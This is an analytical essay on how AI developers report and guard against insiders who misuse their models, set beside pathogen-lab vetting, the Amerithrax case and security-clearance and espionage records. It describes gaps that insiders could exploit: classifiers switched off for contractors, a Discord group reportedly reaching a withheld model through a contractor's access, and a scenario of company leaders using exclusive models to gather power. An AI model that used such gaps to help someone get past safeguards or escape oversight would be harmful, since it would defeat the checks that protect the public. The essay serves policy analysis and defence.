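The reason with the clearest published support is security. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators their reporting on insiders in a confidential annex, separate from their reporting on misbehaviour by the AI itself. They argue that describing who gets access and how the company vets and monitors people could guide a malicious insider. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems, for the same reason. METR, which generally wants more openness, also accepts that transparency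 sometimes comes at the expense of security, and that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret provides some protection.

The danger of disclosing something depends on what an insider would learn from it. Anthropic published the tiny share of general internal traffic that it checked, a figure that would be useful to someone planning misuse. It also disclosed in February that it had given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results weren't useful enough. But a malicious employee would learn nothing new from a sentence acknowledging that employees might misuse the helpful-only version, because that person already knows the version exists and may be using it every day.

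Secrecy also protects less against staff than one might expect. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. But the company made the redacted text available to its technical employees. Sharing it is sensible if the aim is to have many people check the work. The redactions keep the text from outsiders and most contractors, but not from a malicious engineer at the company. A company would have to restrict the document internally too if it wanted to hide its defences from its own staff.

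Publication has benefits that a confidential annex lacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. A regulator who reads about missing classifiers in confidence might not be free to warn the company's competitors. Outside researchers can also find mistakes in a published argument. Knowing that a company reads its logs might deter an insider, though there is no evidence here of how large that effect would be.

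Developers can publish the same information later. METR compares openness about AI capabilities to the way security researchers handle newly discovered software flaws, which they don't have to announce immediately. Anthropic similarly published details of the contractor gap about four months after it had closed, when they were far more useful to other developers than to an attacker.

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic also asked its model Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. The reviewer was hardly independent, and the incident concerned a model's behaviour rather than an insider's, but a company can also describe insider risks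 without giving the details somebody would need to exploit them.

In February, Anthropic published how many exemptions one company could use, but redacted part of its account of how it vets exempted customers. Readers could see how large the group was without learning how to get into it. So concern about disclosure justifies withholding monitoring triggers, vetting criteria and gaps that are still open, but not hiding that a group has access, roughly how large it is, or that the developer has assessed it.

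Delaney and colleagues' proposal could unintentionally remove insiders from the public summary, since most reporting on them would move into the annex. Delaney and colleagues do ask developers to explain in their reports to regulators why they have left out a category of evidence, because otherwise nobody could distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap. A natural extension would be to require a sentence in the public version saying that an annex exists and which groups it covers. The proposal also depends on regulators who can understand what they receive, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge.

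### Public models already give most of the help

The marginal-risk standard could also explain the omission, though this is an inference. Under that standard, insiders add little risk if their access gives them no advantage over the public. Delaney and colleagues use the standard to decide what evidence a developer should provide, and they ask for comparisons with public models.

How much an insider gains over the public depends on the model. A contractor using a model that the public also has gains only what the classifiers would have blocked. An employee using Model 2 may gain a good deal more. The argument that insiders gain nothing important is weakest when a developer withholds a model because of what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company can't easily claim both that a model is too dangerous for the public and that the people who have it gain nothing important over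 the public. This conflict doesn't arise if the company withheld the model for another reason, such as cost or to keep an advantage.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. In February, Anthropic rated both the risk its systems add to that of other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second kind of rating matters for insiders. If ten companies each had the same poorly monitored internal model, each could argue that it adds only a tenth of the industry's total risk, and none would have a reason to call the risk large. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons avoids a related problem by comparing today's models with a world with only the best AI of 2023, so improvements in public models don't make the next one look harmless.

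A marginal-risk argument can justify discussing insiders only briefly if the developer has assessed how much risk is added by the model version insiders use, but not otherwise.

### Naming colleagues as suspects has costs

Public assessments may leave insiders out because of how naming them as a threat could affect staff and contractors. Almost all of this is inference, although the concern may influence people more than they would admit. Employees could resent a document that presents them as possible mass murderers and might become less willing to report their own mistakes. A vendor might object to its workers being singled out. Close monitoring of staff could also expose someone who was preparing to tell a regulator about a safety problem. One METR post recommends both better internal monitoring and much stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the two could conflict if the managers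 being reported control the logs.

Only Delaney and colleagues mention legal limits. They ask developers to report how many people have been flagged as possible insider risks, but only as far as employment and privacy law allows. This limit is sensible because if a company reported that one of the six people who can retrain a model was under review, coworkers could probably work out who it was. The company could give a range or combine several groups instead.

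A company can still write about roles. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework both mention malicious insiders, so both companies have already been willing to raise this awkward subject in general terms. A risk report can discuss insiders without accusing anyone, just as banks require two people to open a vault without accusing either of theft. The harm to colleagues justifies withholding names, individual cases and very small counts.

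### Insiders who might use a model to take power

Most of the discussion so far concerns a person who wants help with an attack. A separate worry is that the people who run a company, or a small group inside it, could use exclusive access to a very capable model to gain power over everyone else. METR wrote that society probably doesn't want "a few individuals to decide how to use incredibly powerful AI systems in secret".

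Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses its best models to automate AI research, which produces better models that speed up the research again. As the leading company pulls further ahead, it has a reason to release less, because each release would help its competitors. Outsiders can no longer see what the models can do, and the company accumulates economic and political power undetected. This could eventually disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

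Several of the usual reassurances about misuse don't hold for insiders. Their small number makes things worse, because the danger comes from the concentration of access. Comparing the model with public ones doesn't help either, since the insiders' power comes from the gap between the models. Refusals might provide some protection against openly illegal requests, but much of the work could consist of tasks that look ordinary one at a time, such as planning, persuasion and market research. The people under suspicion may also be the ones who approve the monitoring, sign the risk report and decide what to keep confidential.

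Using a model to seize power requires much more than ordinary insider misuse does. The model would have to stay far more capable than its competitors for long enough to matter, and many people who might refuse or talk would have to cooperate. A rival with a similar model could also expose or counter the attempt. These are reasons to think the scenario is unlikely while several companies remain close in capability, but they are weaker if AI research speeds up sharply, because a lead of a few months might then matter much more.

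Anthropic's policy acknowledges the possibility indirectly, by attaching the recommendation on malicious insiders to models that could automate research in fields where fast progress might disrupt the global balance of power. thezvi objects that the measures Anthropic plans for that threshold don't address concentration of power. He is mostly right, because comprehensive logs could reveal an engineer's private project but don't restrain executives who control the logs. The outside review that Anthropic also plans would help more, if the reviewers could see how the leadership uses the models. Stix and colleagues propose giving people access according to need, creating a dedicated oversight board, and sharing information with government agencies. Sharing information with a government offers less protection if that government is a partner in the project, a possibility they note but don't examine.

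Their report also shows how misuse by ordinary staff gets left out. They explicitly exclude other misuse scenarios to concentrate on loss of control and the accumulation of power. Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, cover biological weapons and cyber attacks by insiders but not a seizure of power. Each choice is defensible in a single paper, but someone who read only one of them would get an incomplete list of what insiders might do.

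### What a reader can conclude from silence

If a report doesn't mention a threat route, readers can't tell whether nobody considered it or the developer considered it and kept it confidential. Anthropic's February report redacted one threat route, so readers could at least tell that the company had considered something it didn't want to describe. Until August, a generous reader could have supposed that the redacted route covered the contractors' platforms.

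How much silence reveals depends on what careful developers normally do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers have assessed insider misuse, and that those who haven't never mention it. If 6 in 10 of the careful ones mention it publicly, the chance that a silent developer has done the work is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

If we start by assuming a 50% chance that a developer has assessed the risk from insiders, its silence on the subject tells us little when confidentiality is the norm. If only 1 in 10 developers that have done the work mention it publicly, silence lowers the chance to about 47%. If all of them published one sentence about it, which would barely weaken their security, silence would show that a developer hadn't done the work.

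A company could claim to have assessed this group without doing the work. GovAI notes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and thezvi's favourable view of the August report depends on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst of what it knows. Letting an outsider read the confidential parts can reduce this problem. For its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. That report was about sabotage by models, but the same arrangement would work for reports on misuse by insiders. If neither the developer nor a reviewer mentions a group, it is safest to assume that the published risk rating doesn't cover it.

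## How do laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens guard against their own staff?

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must by law plan for malicious staff. The rules cover *select agents*, a federal list of bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or plants. To keep one, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, which jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program.

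The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) gives laboratories three examples of an insider threat: an infiltrator who poses as a legitimate researcher, a researcher whom outsiders coerce or manipulate into handing over access or expertise, and a legitimate employee who turns to misuse after a major life event. Checks at hiring may stop the infiltrator, but the other two may have nothing to hide when they apply.

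### The federal rules

*§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a US regulation in the eCFR, prohibits access to these agents and toxins without federal approval, which lasts at most three years. Access includes "the ability to gain possession" of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it.

Approval depends on a security risk assessment by the FBI. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), a set of slides, lists the facts that disqualify an applicant:

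- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- being a fugitive from justice
- unlawful drug use, which includes using cannabis in the past year even where state law allows it
- being in the United States unlawfully
- committal to a mental institution, or a formal ruling of mental incapacity
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- citizenship of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident, or acting for such a country's government
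- membership of a terrorist organisation, or acting on its behalf

The government may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being a foreign agent. It can refuse anyone if necessary to protect public health and safety. Applicants can appeal.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page describes the aim as keeping select agents away from people "who might intend to misuse them". But most of the disqualifying criteria have little to do with intent. They are facts that a database can hold, so the check is quick and fairly consistent but unlikely to catch a malicious person with a clean record.

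By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6% of the number assessed. The true share of people restricted must be somewhat higher, because anyone who stays in the field needs a new assessment every three years and so is counted more than once. The FBI was continuously monitoring 10,736 people at 264 institutions, an average of about 41 per institution.

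The Department of Health and Human Services rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a top tier, Tier 1, for the agents with "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the worst potential consequences. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must itself assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and must keep assessing them afterwards. eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security* also requires these laboratories to have at least three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and limits on who may enter outside working hours. The regulation requires procedures for judging suitability but doesn't set a standard that people must meet, so two institutions could reach different decisions about the same person.

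As of August 2026, the government had last amended the regulations' section on access in 2017 and their section on security in 2018. The Federal Select Agent Program last revised its suitability guidance in June 2022. Other parts of the regulations, such as the list of agents, may have changed more recently.

### What happens to one applicant

When a microbiologist accepts a job at a university laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent, she sends the FBI Form FD-961 with her fingerprints. She has to be in the United States already, and if she isn't a citizen she needs a valid visa or permanent residence.

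An FBI analyst searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, Canadian police data, mental-health records from the military and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and classified FBI files. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* calls this an "electronic records check". The FBI sends the result to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

The university then makes its own assessment. It might check her past addresses, jobs, degrees and any criminal record, including lesser offences that are not on the FBI's list. It might also interview her and ask former colleagues whether she is reliable, has conflicting loyalties or could be coerced, and whether they would hire her again. If she has an old arrest, being open about it may count in her favour, but trying to hide it would count against her. Nearly all of these steps are recommendations, and privacy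 and employment laws limit what the university can ask.

If the university approves her, the laboratory's responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, decides whether she needs access at all hours or only during the working day. She attends a briefing on insider threats every year and must report anything that might affect her own suitability or a colleague's. Examples in the guidance include growing withdrawal, unexplained absences, threats, and experiments that don't match the official project. She can also ask to give up her access temporarily, for instance during a long illness, and the laboratory doesn't have to report this to the government.

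The FBI continues to check for new records, such as an arrest, while a staff member holds approval. If a disqualifying fact emerges, the responsible official must end that person's access immediately and notify the government.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a mail-sorting centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

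After a seven-year investigation of more than 1,000 possible suspects, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had carried out the mailings alone. Genetic tests pointed to RMR-1029, a batch of spores that he had made and looked after. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends just before each mailing, which wasn't his habit before or afterwards, and he couldn't explain why. The vaccine programme he had spent his career on was failing, and the attacks revived it.

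Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes the case as largely circumstantial.

The National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the work took. The time could have ranged from two or three days to several months. If the work could have taken months, the late nights just before each mailing are weaker evidence.

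The council took no view on whether Ivins was guilty. Alice Gast, who chaired the review panel, called the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (The Washington Times, 2011). The FBI replied that it had relied on the investigation as a whole (KUNC, *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case*, 2011).

Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the spores very probably came from a laboratory's stock. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Laboratories around the world had shared the strain, so this doesn't prove that an insider mailed the spores.

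### What the screeners missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. Its report, *The Amerithrax Case*, came out in 2011. According to *Panel*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, the panel found that Ivins already had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980. If investigators had known about that history, it would have barred him from a secret-level clearance and therefore from access to anthrax.

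Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms, but he had named a former psychiatrist on other disclosure forms and signed waivers of his medical privacy. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Many colleagues saw his condition deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory and did not report it. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and he could work with the Ames strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

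Today's FBI check might not have stopped Ivins before 2001 either. The published findings describe treatment by psychiatrists, which isn't on the list of disqualifying facts. The Department of Justice also reported that he had twice burgled sorority houses, but a records check finds only recorded crimes. The government introduced the check after the attacks, and Ivins kept his access for years afterwards, so he presumably passed it. A suitability assessment would have been more likely to stop him, but only if somebody had followed up on what he disclosed.

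The panel's chairman had consulted with the FBI on the case. Because the panel studied only one man, whom the FBI had already identified, it couldn't show how many harmless researchers with similar histories a stricter rule would have excluded. Such a rule might also discourage researchers from getting treatment. The panel's findings support following up the information an institution already has, which is a more modest task than predicting who will become a terrorist. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

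### The dispute over stricter screening

Ivins's death prompted a debate about whether pathogen laboratories should adopt *personnel reliability programmes* like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes can add psychological evaluations, polygraph tests, drug and alcohol screening, and credit checks to the usual background investigation. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme, calling it "unnecessary at this time".

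The board found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify people who pose a threat. This is its best argument, because malicious people are so rare that even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that one of the 10,736 people under FBI monitoring intends an attack, and that a psychological test catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The test would flag about 537 harmless people and have an 80% chance of flagging the malicious one. Dismissing everyone flagged would mean losing hundreds of researchers, and investigating them all would require a second, much better test.

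False suspicion harms innocent people. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, a former researcher at the same laboratory became publicly known as a person of interest in 2002. The FBI later excluded him conclusively because he never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029.

The board's other arguments are weaker. It took the very low failure rate in the FBI's check as evidence that institutions already screened people extremely well, but the rate would also be low if people with disqualifying records didn't apply, or if malicious applicants had clean records. The board also feared that burdensome rules would push talented young scientists into other fields, drive research out of universities and perhaps out of the country, and isolate the researchers who remained, which could increase the insider threat. These fears are plausible, but the board offered them as possibilities and did not measure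 them, while demanding better evidence from supporters of the programmes.

It also reported that many of the people it consulted considered a culture of responsibility the best defence, and many cited engaged leadership as the most effective. Two years later, the behavioural panel found that Ivins's colleagues had been too complacent to report what they saw. This finding could support either improving the culture or not depending on it.

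The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) treats screening staff and monitoring them afterwards as separate problems. It notes that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. That is a good reason to keep monitoring people, but it doesn't show that screening is useless. Anyone kept out by screening would have had no access to misuse, and so wouldn't appear among those cases.

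The 2012 rule fell between the two positions. It created a top tier, which fits the board's advice to reduce or stratify the list, and required suitability assessments for that tier, but it let each institution choose its methods.

The laboratories' history also gives a very rough ceiling on how common malicious insiders are. Suppose about 10,000 people had access in each of the past 20 years, which is 200,000 person-years, and none of them used an agent in an attack, as far as anyone knows. With no events in $n$ person-years, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about

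$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{67{,}000}$$

This upper bound is reassuring for one laboratory with 41 people. For 50,000 people, it allows up to 0.75 attackers a year, which would mean about a 53% chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but 20 years without a known attack in a small profession can't establish that.

### Two people in the room, and counting the samples

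A *two-person rule* forbids anyone to work alone with dangerous material. It seems well suited to the Ivins case, since the FBI's evidence included his nights alone in the laboratory. But *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, Imperiale's slides from the board's 2009 consultation, recorded a "general lack of support" for the rule. The current security regulation doesn't require it, even for Tier 1 agents. Laboratories only have to limit entry outside normal hours to people the responsible official has approved, and a senior anthrax researcher like Ivins would probably have obtained that approval.

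No published trial or before-and-after comparison seems to show how much a two-person rule reduces misuse of pathogens. The rule would probably make it harder to use a laboratory's equipment in secret for several nights. It would do less against someone who pockets a tiny sample while a colleague looks away, and it would fail if the colleague didn't understand the work or was an accomplice.

Inventories have a more basic weakness. The advisory board noted that most select agents can be grown into large quantities from a very small sample. The National Research Council found that even if the anthrax in the letters descended from RMR-1029, somebody must have grown new spores from it. Measuring how much remained in the flask might therefore have revealed nothing.

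The regulation requires a full audit of stored agents when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. An audit can reveal a missing vial or a neglected freezer, and it shows who was responsible for what. Investigators can also use these records after an attack. According to PBS, the FBI ruled out as many as 419 people who could have had access to Ivins's flask or to spores he had shared.

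### What carries over to AI models

None of these biosecurity documents discusses AI, so the comparison is an inference.

| Laboratory rule | Nearest equivalent for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Approved people in registered places | A register of who can use each version, and by what route | Well for people, poorly for places |
| FBI records check | The same check, if a law allowed it | Not without the government |
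| A named list of agents, with a top tier | A list of model versions and the safeguards each lacks | Well, with much more frequent updates |
| Suitability judged by the institution | Suitability judged by the employer | Well for staff, poorly for vendors' workers |
| Reports from colleagues | Reports from colleagues, plus software that reads logs | Well in close teams, poorly among remote contractors |
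| Inventory audits | Logs of queries, and audits of keys and permissions | Better than in a laboratory, if the logs are complete |
| A two-person rule (proposed, not required) | A second person who approves the work | Well for retraining a model, poorly for mass chat |

The laboratories' definition of access would help AI developers immediately because it includes the ability to gain possession. A developer that used it would have to look for every route to a model as well as count the people with permission. The developer might still have missed the contractors who obtained an API key, because it couldn't list a flaw it didn't know about. The rule against sharing keycards or passwords also applies to shared accounts like those in the press reports about the Discord group.

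AI developers would find it harder to copy the rule that pathogens be kept in registered places. A pathogen sits behind three barriers, while a person can query a model from anywhere with an internet connection. A developer could require the most dangerous versions of a model to run only in a supervised room, but that would be impractical for tens of thousands of contractors.

A list of dangerous models would also go out of date quickly. The government reviews its list of agents every two years, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it. A developer would do better to define its top tier by properties, for example any model above a stated level of biological ability whose classifiers are off. That definition would cover a new version from its first day.

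The laboratory system depends on the institution that grants access knowing the worker, but when an AI developer hires through a vendor, it is the vendor that knows the worker. The closest case in the guidance is a visiting trainee. The host laboratory may rely on checks by the trainee's own institution, but it has to confirm what those checks covered, complete any that are missing and keep a record. It can refuse anyone whose status it can't verify. The guidance also suggests keeping trainees away from freezers they don't need. An AI developer could demand the same checks of its vendors without hiring the contractors itself. Anthropic's vendors would often have failed such a check before April 2026.

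A developer can't reproduce the FBI's check, because a private company can't search classified files. A government check with a right of appeal, like the one laboratory workers have, would be valuable for outside evaluators. If a developer alone decides who is suitable to examine its models, it can exclude a critic and cite security as the reason.

The roughly 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's platforms outnumber the people the FBI monitors for access to select agents by nearly five to one. Giving them the psychological test from the earlier example would wrongly flag about 2,500. It makes more sense to reduce the number of people who need dangerous access. Laboratories can do some of their work with weakened strains, which the government can exempt from the rules. Similarly, a developer can leave the classifiers on for everyone whose task doesn't require turning them off.

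Peer reporting works best among people who see each other every day, and even then it failed at Fort Detrick. Remote contractors may never meet. But one warning sign in the guidance, laboratory work that doesn't match the official project, is much easier to spot in AI conversations, because a developer can keep every prompt and answer and use software to compare them with the assigned task. Nobody has a complete record of what a scientist does at the bench. A second person can also read a conversation afterwards instead of sitting beside the user, although by then the user already has the answer.

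A pathogen is an ingredient of a weapon, while a model's answer is information that somebody still has to act on. The National Academies observed that laboratory workers have access to dangerous strains and may know how to grow them, but not necessarily how to turn them into a weapon. A contractor with chat access to a model usually has neither the strain nor the laboratory, so applying all the Tier 1 rules to every contractor would be excessive. The risk is much greater when one person has both kinds of access, such as a virologist who works with a Tier 1 agent during the week and tests a helpful-only model as a paid red-teamer. Neither employer would necessarily know about the other job.

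## What do security clearance and nuclear programmes show about trusting insiders?

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. More than four million people held one in early 2021, several hundred times as many as the FBI monitors for access to dangerous pathogens. Researchers have also studied known American spies for decades, so there is much more evidence about vetting for security clearances than about vetting in biology. Almost all of it concerns people who gave secrets away rather than people who wanted to kill.

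### How a clearance works

A person needs a federal agency's sponsorship to apply for a security clearance, and that agency also makes the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, part of a 1997 review of government secrecy, describes the steps. An engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance fills in a form about her past homes, jobs, relatives and any criminal history. Investigators check police and credit records, and interview her, her neighbours, former spouses and employers. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) add a polygraph, a medical examination and a psychological evaluation.

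An adjudicator then decides whether the findings matter. Since 2017, agencies have used the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. The adjudicator considers the person as a whole, including how long ago something happened and whether she has changed. An older set of guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations allows approval with a warning that the person may lose her access if there are further incidents. This process is much more flexible than the FBI's fixed list for pathogen laboratories.

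The security clearance process depends heavily on what applicants admit. According to the commission, one study found that in 81% of the cases where investigators uncovered incriminating information, the applicant had supplied it in an interview or on the form. Interviews with neighbours were expensive and produced little. Another study found that the Defense Department decided more than 96% of its cases in the applicant's favour. That could mean that most applicants are trustworthy, that untrustworthy people don't apply, or that the process fails to catch them.

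People with a security clearance may see a particular document only if they also need it for their work, a separate test called *need-to-know*. The commission found that agencies seldom applied this test strictly, except in areas such as special access programmes, which keep lists of the people allowed in. As a result, people cleared on a judgement of their character could often see material they didn't need for their work.

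Agencies used to repeat background investigations periodically, at least every five years for Top Secret clearances, so a bankruptcy in the first year might go unnoticed until the fifth. *Continuous vetting* replaces most of these repeat investigations with regular automated checks of police and other records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* quotes an official report that agencies had enrolled more than two million people by January 2021, nearly half of everyone with a clearance. Continuous vetting shortens the delay, but it finds only what reaches a database, and an employee who has come to hate her employer may have no new records.

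### Programmes that watch people at work

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The following year President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires agencies with access to classified computer networks to run programmes that deter and detect insider threats. Under the minimum standards issued in 2012, an agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff, monitor what people do on classified networks, and combine information from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices.

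The last requirement would be useful at an AI company, because different teams may each know a fact that means little alone. The personnel office may know that an employee is in a bitter dispute with his manager, while the people who read model logs know only that he has started asking about pathogens.

The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (10 CFR 712) goes further for people whose work gives them access to nuclear weapons or large quantities of weapons-usable material. They need a high-level clearance and a new certification every year, which involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological component, a management evaluation and a security review. They also face random drug and alcohol tests. If a supervisor has reason to doubt someone's reliability, that person comes off the sensitive work immediately while officials investigate.

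This arrangement covers people who are ill, exhausted or drinking as well as people who are disloyal. Supervisors can therefore act without accusing anyone of treason, which probably makes them more willing to do so. But attempts at nuclear theft are too rare for anyone to measure how many the yearly reviews prevent.

An AI developer could run a similar programme for the staff who can retrain its models or copy the weights, but not for 50,000 contractors, many of whom have no supervisor who knows them well enough to notice a change.

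### When do spies decide to spy?

Vetting before hiring works best against people who already intend harm, but most known American spies don't seem to have intended it when they were hired. The Moynihan Commission cited research from the Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC) and from Project SLAMMER, which confirmed that few people take a government or contractor job already planning to spy, though the commission gave no percentage. It named two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already foreign agents when the government hired them. It also criticised the clearance system for spending most of its money on the initial investigation.

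*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a PERSEREC study of 209 people, provides the most detailed figures. It covers leaks and some other offences as well as spying for a foreign government.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
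| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Money was a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |

The ages fit the commission's view, since people over 40 have often worked in their field for years, but they don't prove it, because a 45-year-old spy could have been newly hired. Benjamin Bishop is a clear case of a late change. He was a 59-year-old retired Army officer working as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference and began an affair with her. Because the affair began after he was hired, a check at hiring couldn't have found it. He sent her classified information and hid the relationship by changing her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

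But counting caught spies probably understates infiltration. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. She recruited her friend Ana Montes, and in 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba, where they took practice polygraphs. Both then made careers in the US government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years.

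Trained people like these are harder to catch. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* found that, in an older set of 148 cases, almost 40% of volunteer spies failed at their first attempt, compared with 7% of recruited spies. If infiltrators are better at avoiding arrest, any database of arrests will underrepresent them, so their rarity in such data doesn't show that initial vetting is pointless.

The growing share of offenders without clearances also matters for AI companies, because vetting everyone who has access doesn't screen their friends. Some of these offenders passed on unclassified material, but the most common method was to rely on somebody else's access. Of the 62 uncleared offenders in Herbig's study, 21 had an accomplice with current access to secrets. The Discord group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access worked in much the same way.

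Of the 67 people who began after 1989, 37 held clearances, or about 1.4 a year. Between three and four million people held clearances for most of that period, so there was roughly one known offender per two to three million cleared people each year. At that rate, a group of 50,000 would produce one known offender about every 50 years.

The rate of known cases among cleared people is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who was never caught or whose case stayed secret. It also doesn't show how much vetting helped, because nobody can observe what the rejected applicants would have done with a clearance. The contractors on Anthropic's platforms had been through much weaker checks, so there is little reason to assume that their rate is as low as even the true rate among cleared people.

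### Warnings that nobody acted on

Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii when he copied a very large number of classified documents, which journalists began publishing in June 2013. A 2016 review by the House Intelligence Committee found that managers had reprimanded him over a workplace dispute about two weeks before he began downloading documents in bulk. Snowden says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. Either way, his case shows that someone the government has judged trustworthy enough for a clearance can later decide that their duty lies elsewhere.

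Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, and posted classified documents to a Discord group until his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had caught him taking notes from classified intelligence and had told him to stop looking for material unrelated to his job, but he continued. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of the unit deliberately failed to report what they knew to security officials, though they understood their duty to do so. The unit had also encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings, which weakened the distinction between maintaining the system and reading what was on it.

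Teixeira had a clearance and a legitimate reason to use the network, but he didn't need most of what he read. An engineer who maintains the servers behind a helpful-only model is in a similar position. He may need to restart the service and confirm that it responds, but he doesn't need to hold long conversations with the model about virology.

Organisations often fail to act on warnings about insiders. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected mistakes from nuclear plants, banks, armies and bodyguards as lessons for nuclear managers. They report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years. His superiors kept giving him positive evaluations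 because removing him would have been slow and unpleasant, and he was about to move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his e-mails to a suspected terrorist, but each believed that the other was watching him.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had previously worried supervisors or colleagues by their behaviour. This figure is of limited use for identifying saboteurs, because the study started from known saboteurs and can't show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. If 5% of a workforce does so in a given year, a company with 5,000 employees has 250 people to look into, most likely with no saboteur among them. Worrying behaviour therefore justifies asking a few questions about each person, but not dismissing them.

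Several of their other cases have close parallels at AI companies:

- **Controls that staff know are off.** At a Russian institute that held weapons-grade material, workers switched off the more sensitive radiation detector on Thursdays, when a neighbouring building set it off. Every insider knew which day to choose. Anthropic's missing classifiers were less obvious, but a contractor who asked one openly dangerous question could have discovered the gap.
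- **Insiders who can watch the investigators.** Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence and spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. An engineer who can read or edit the logs of model use has the same advantage.
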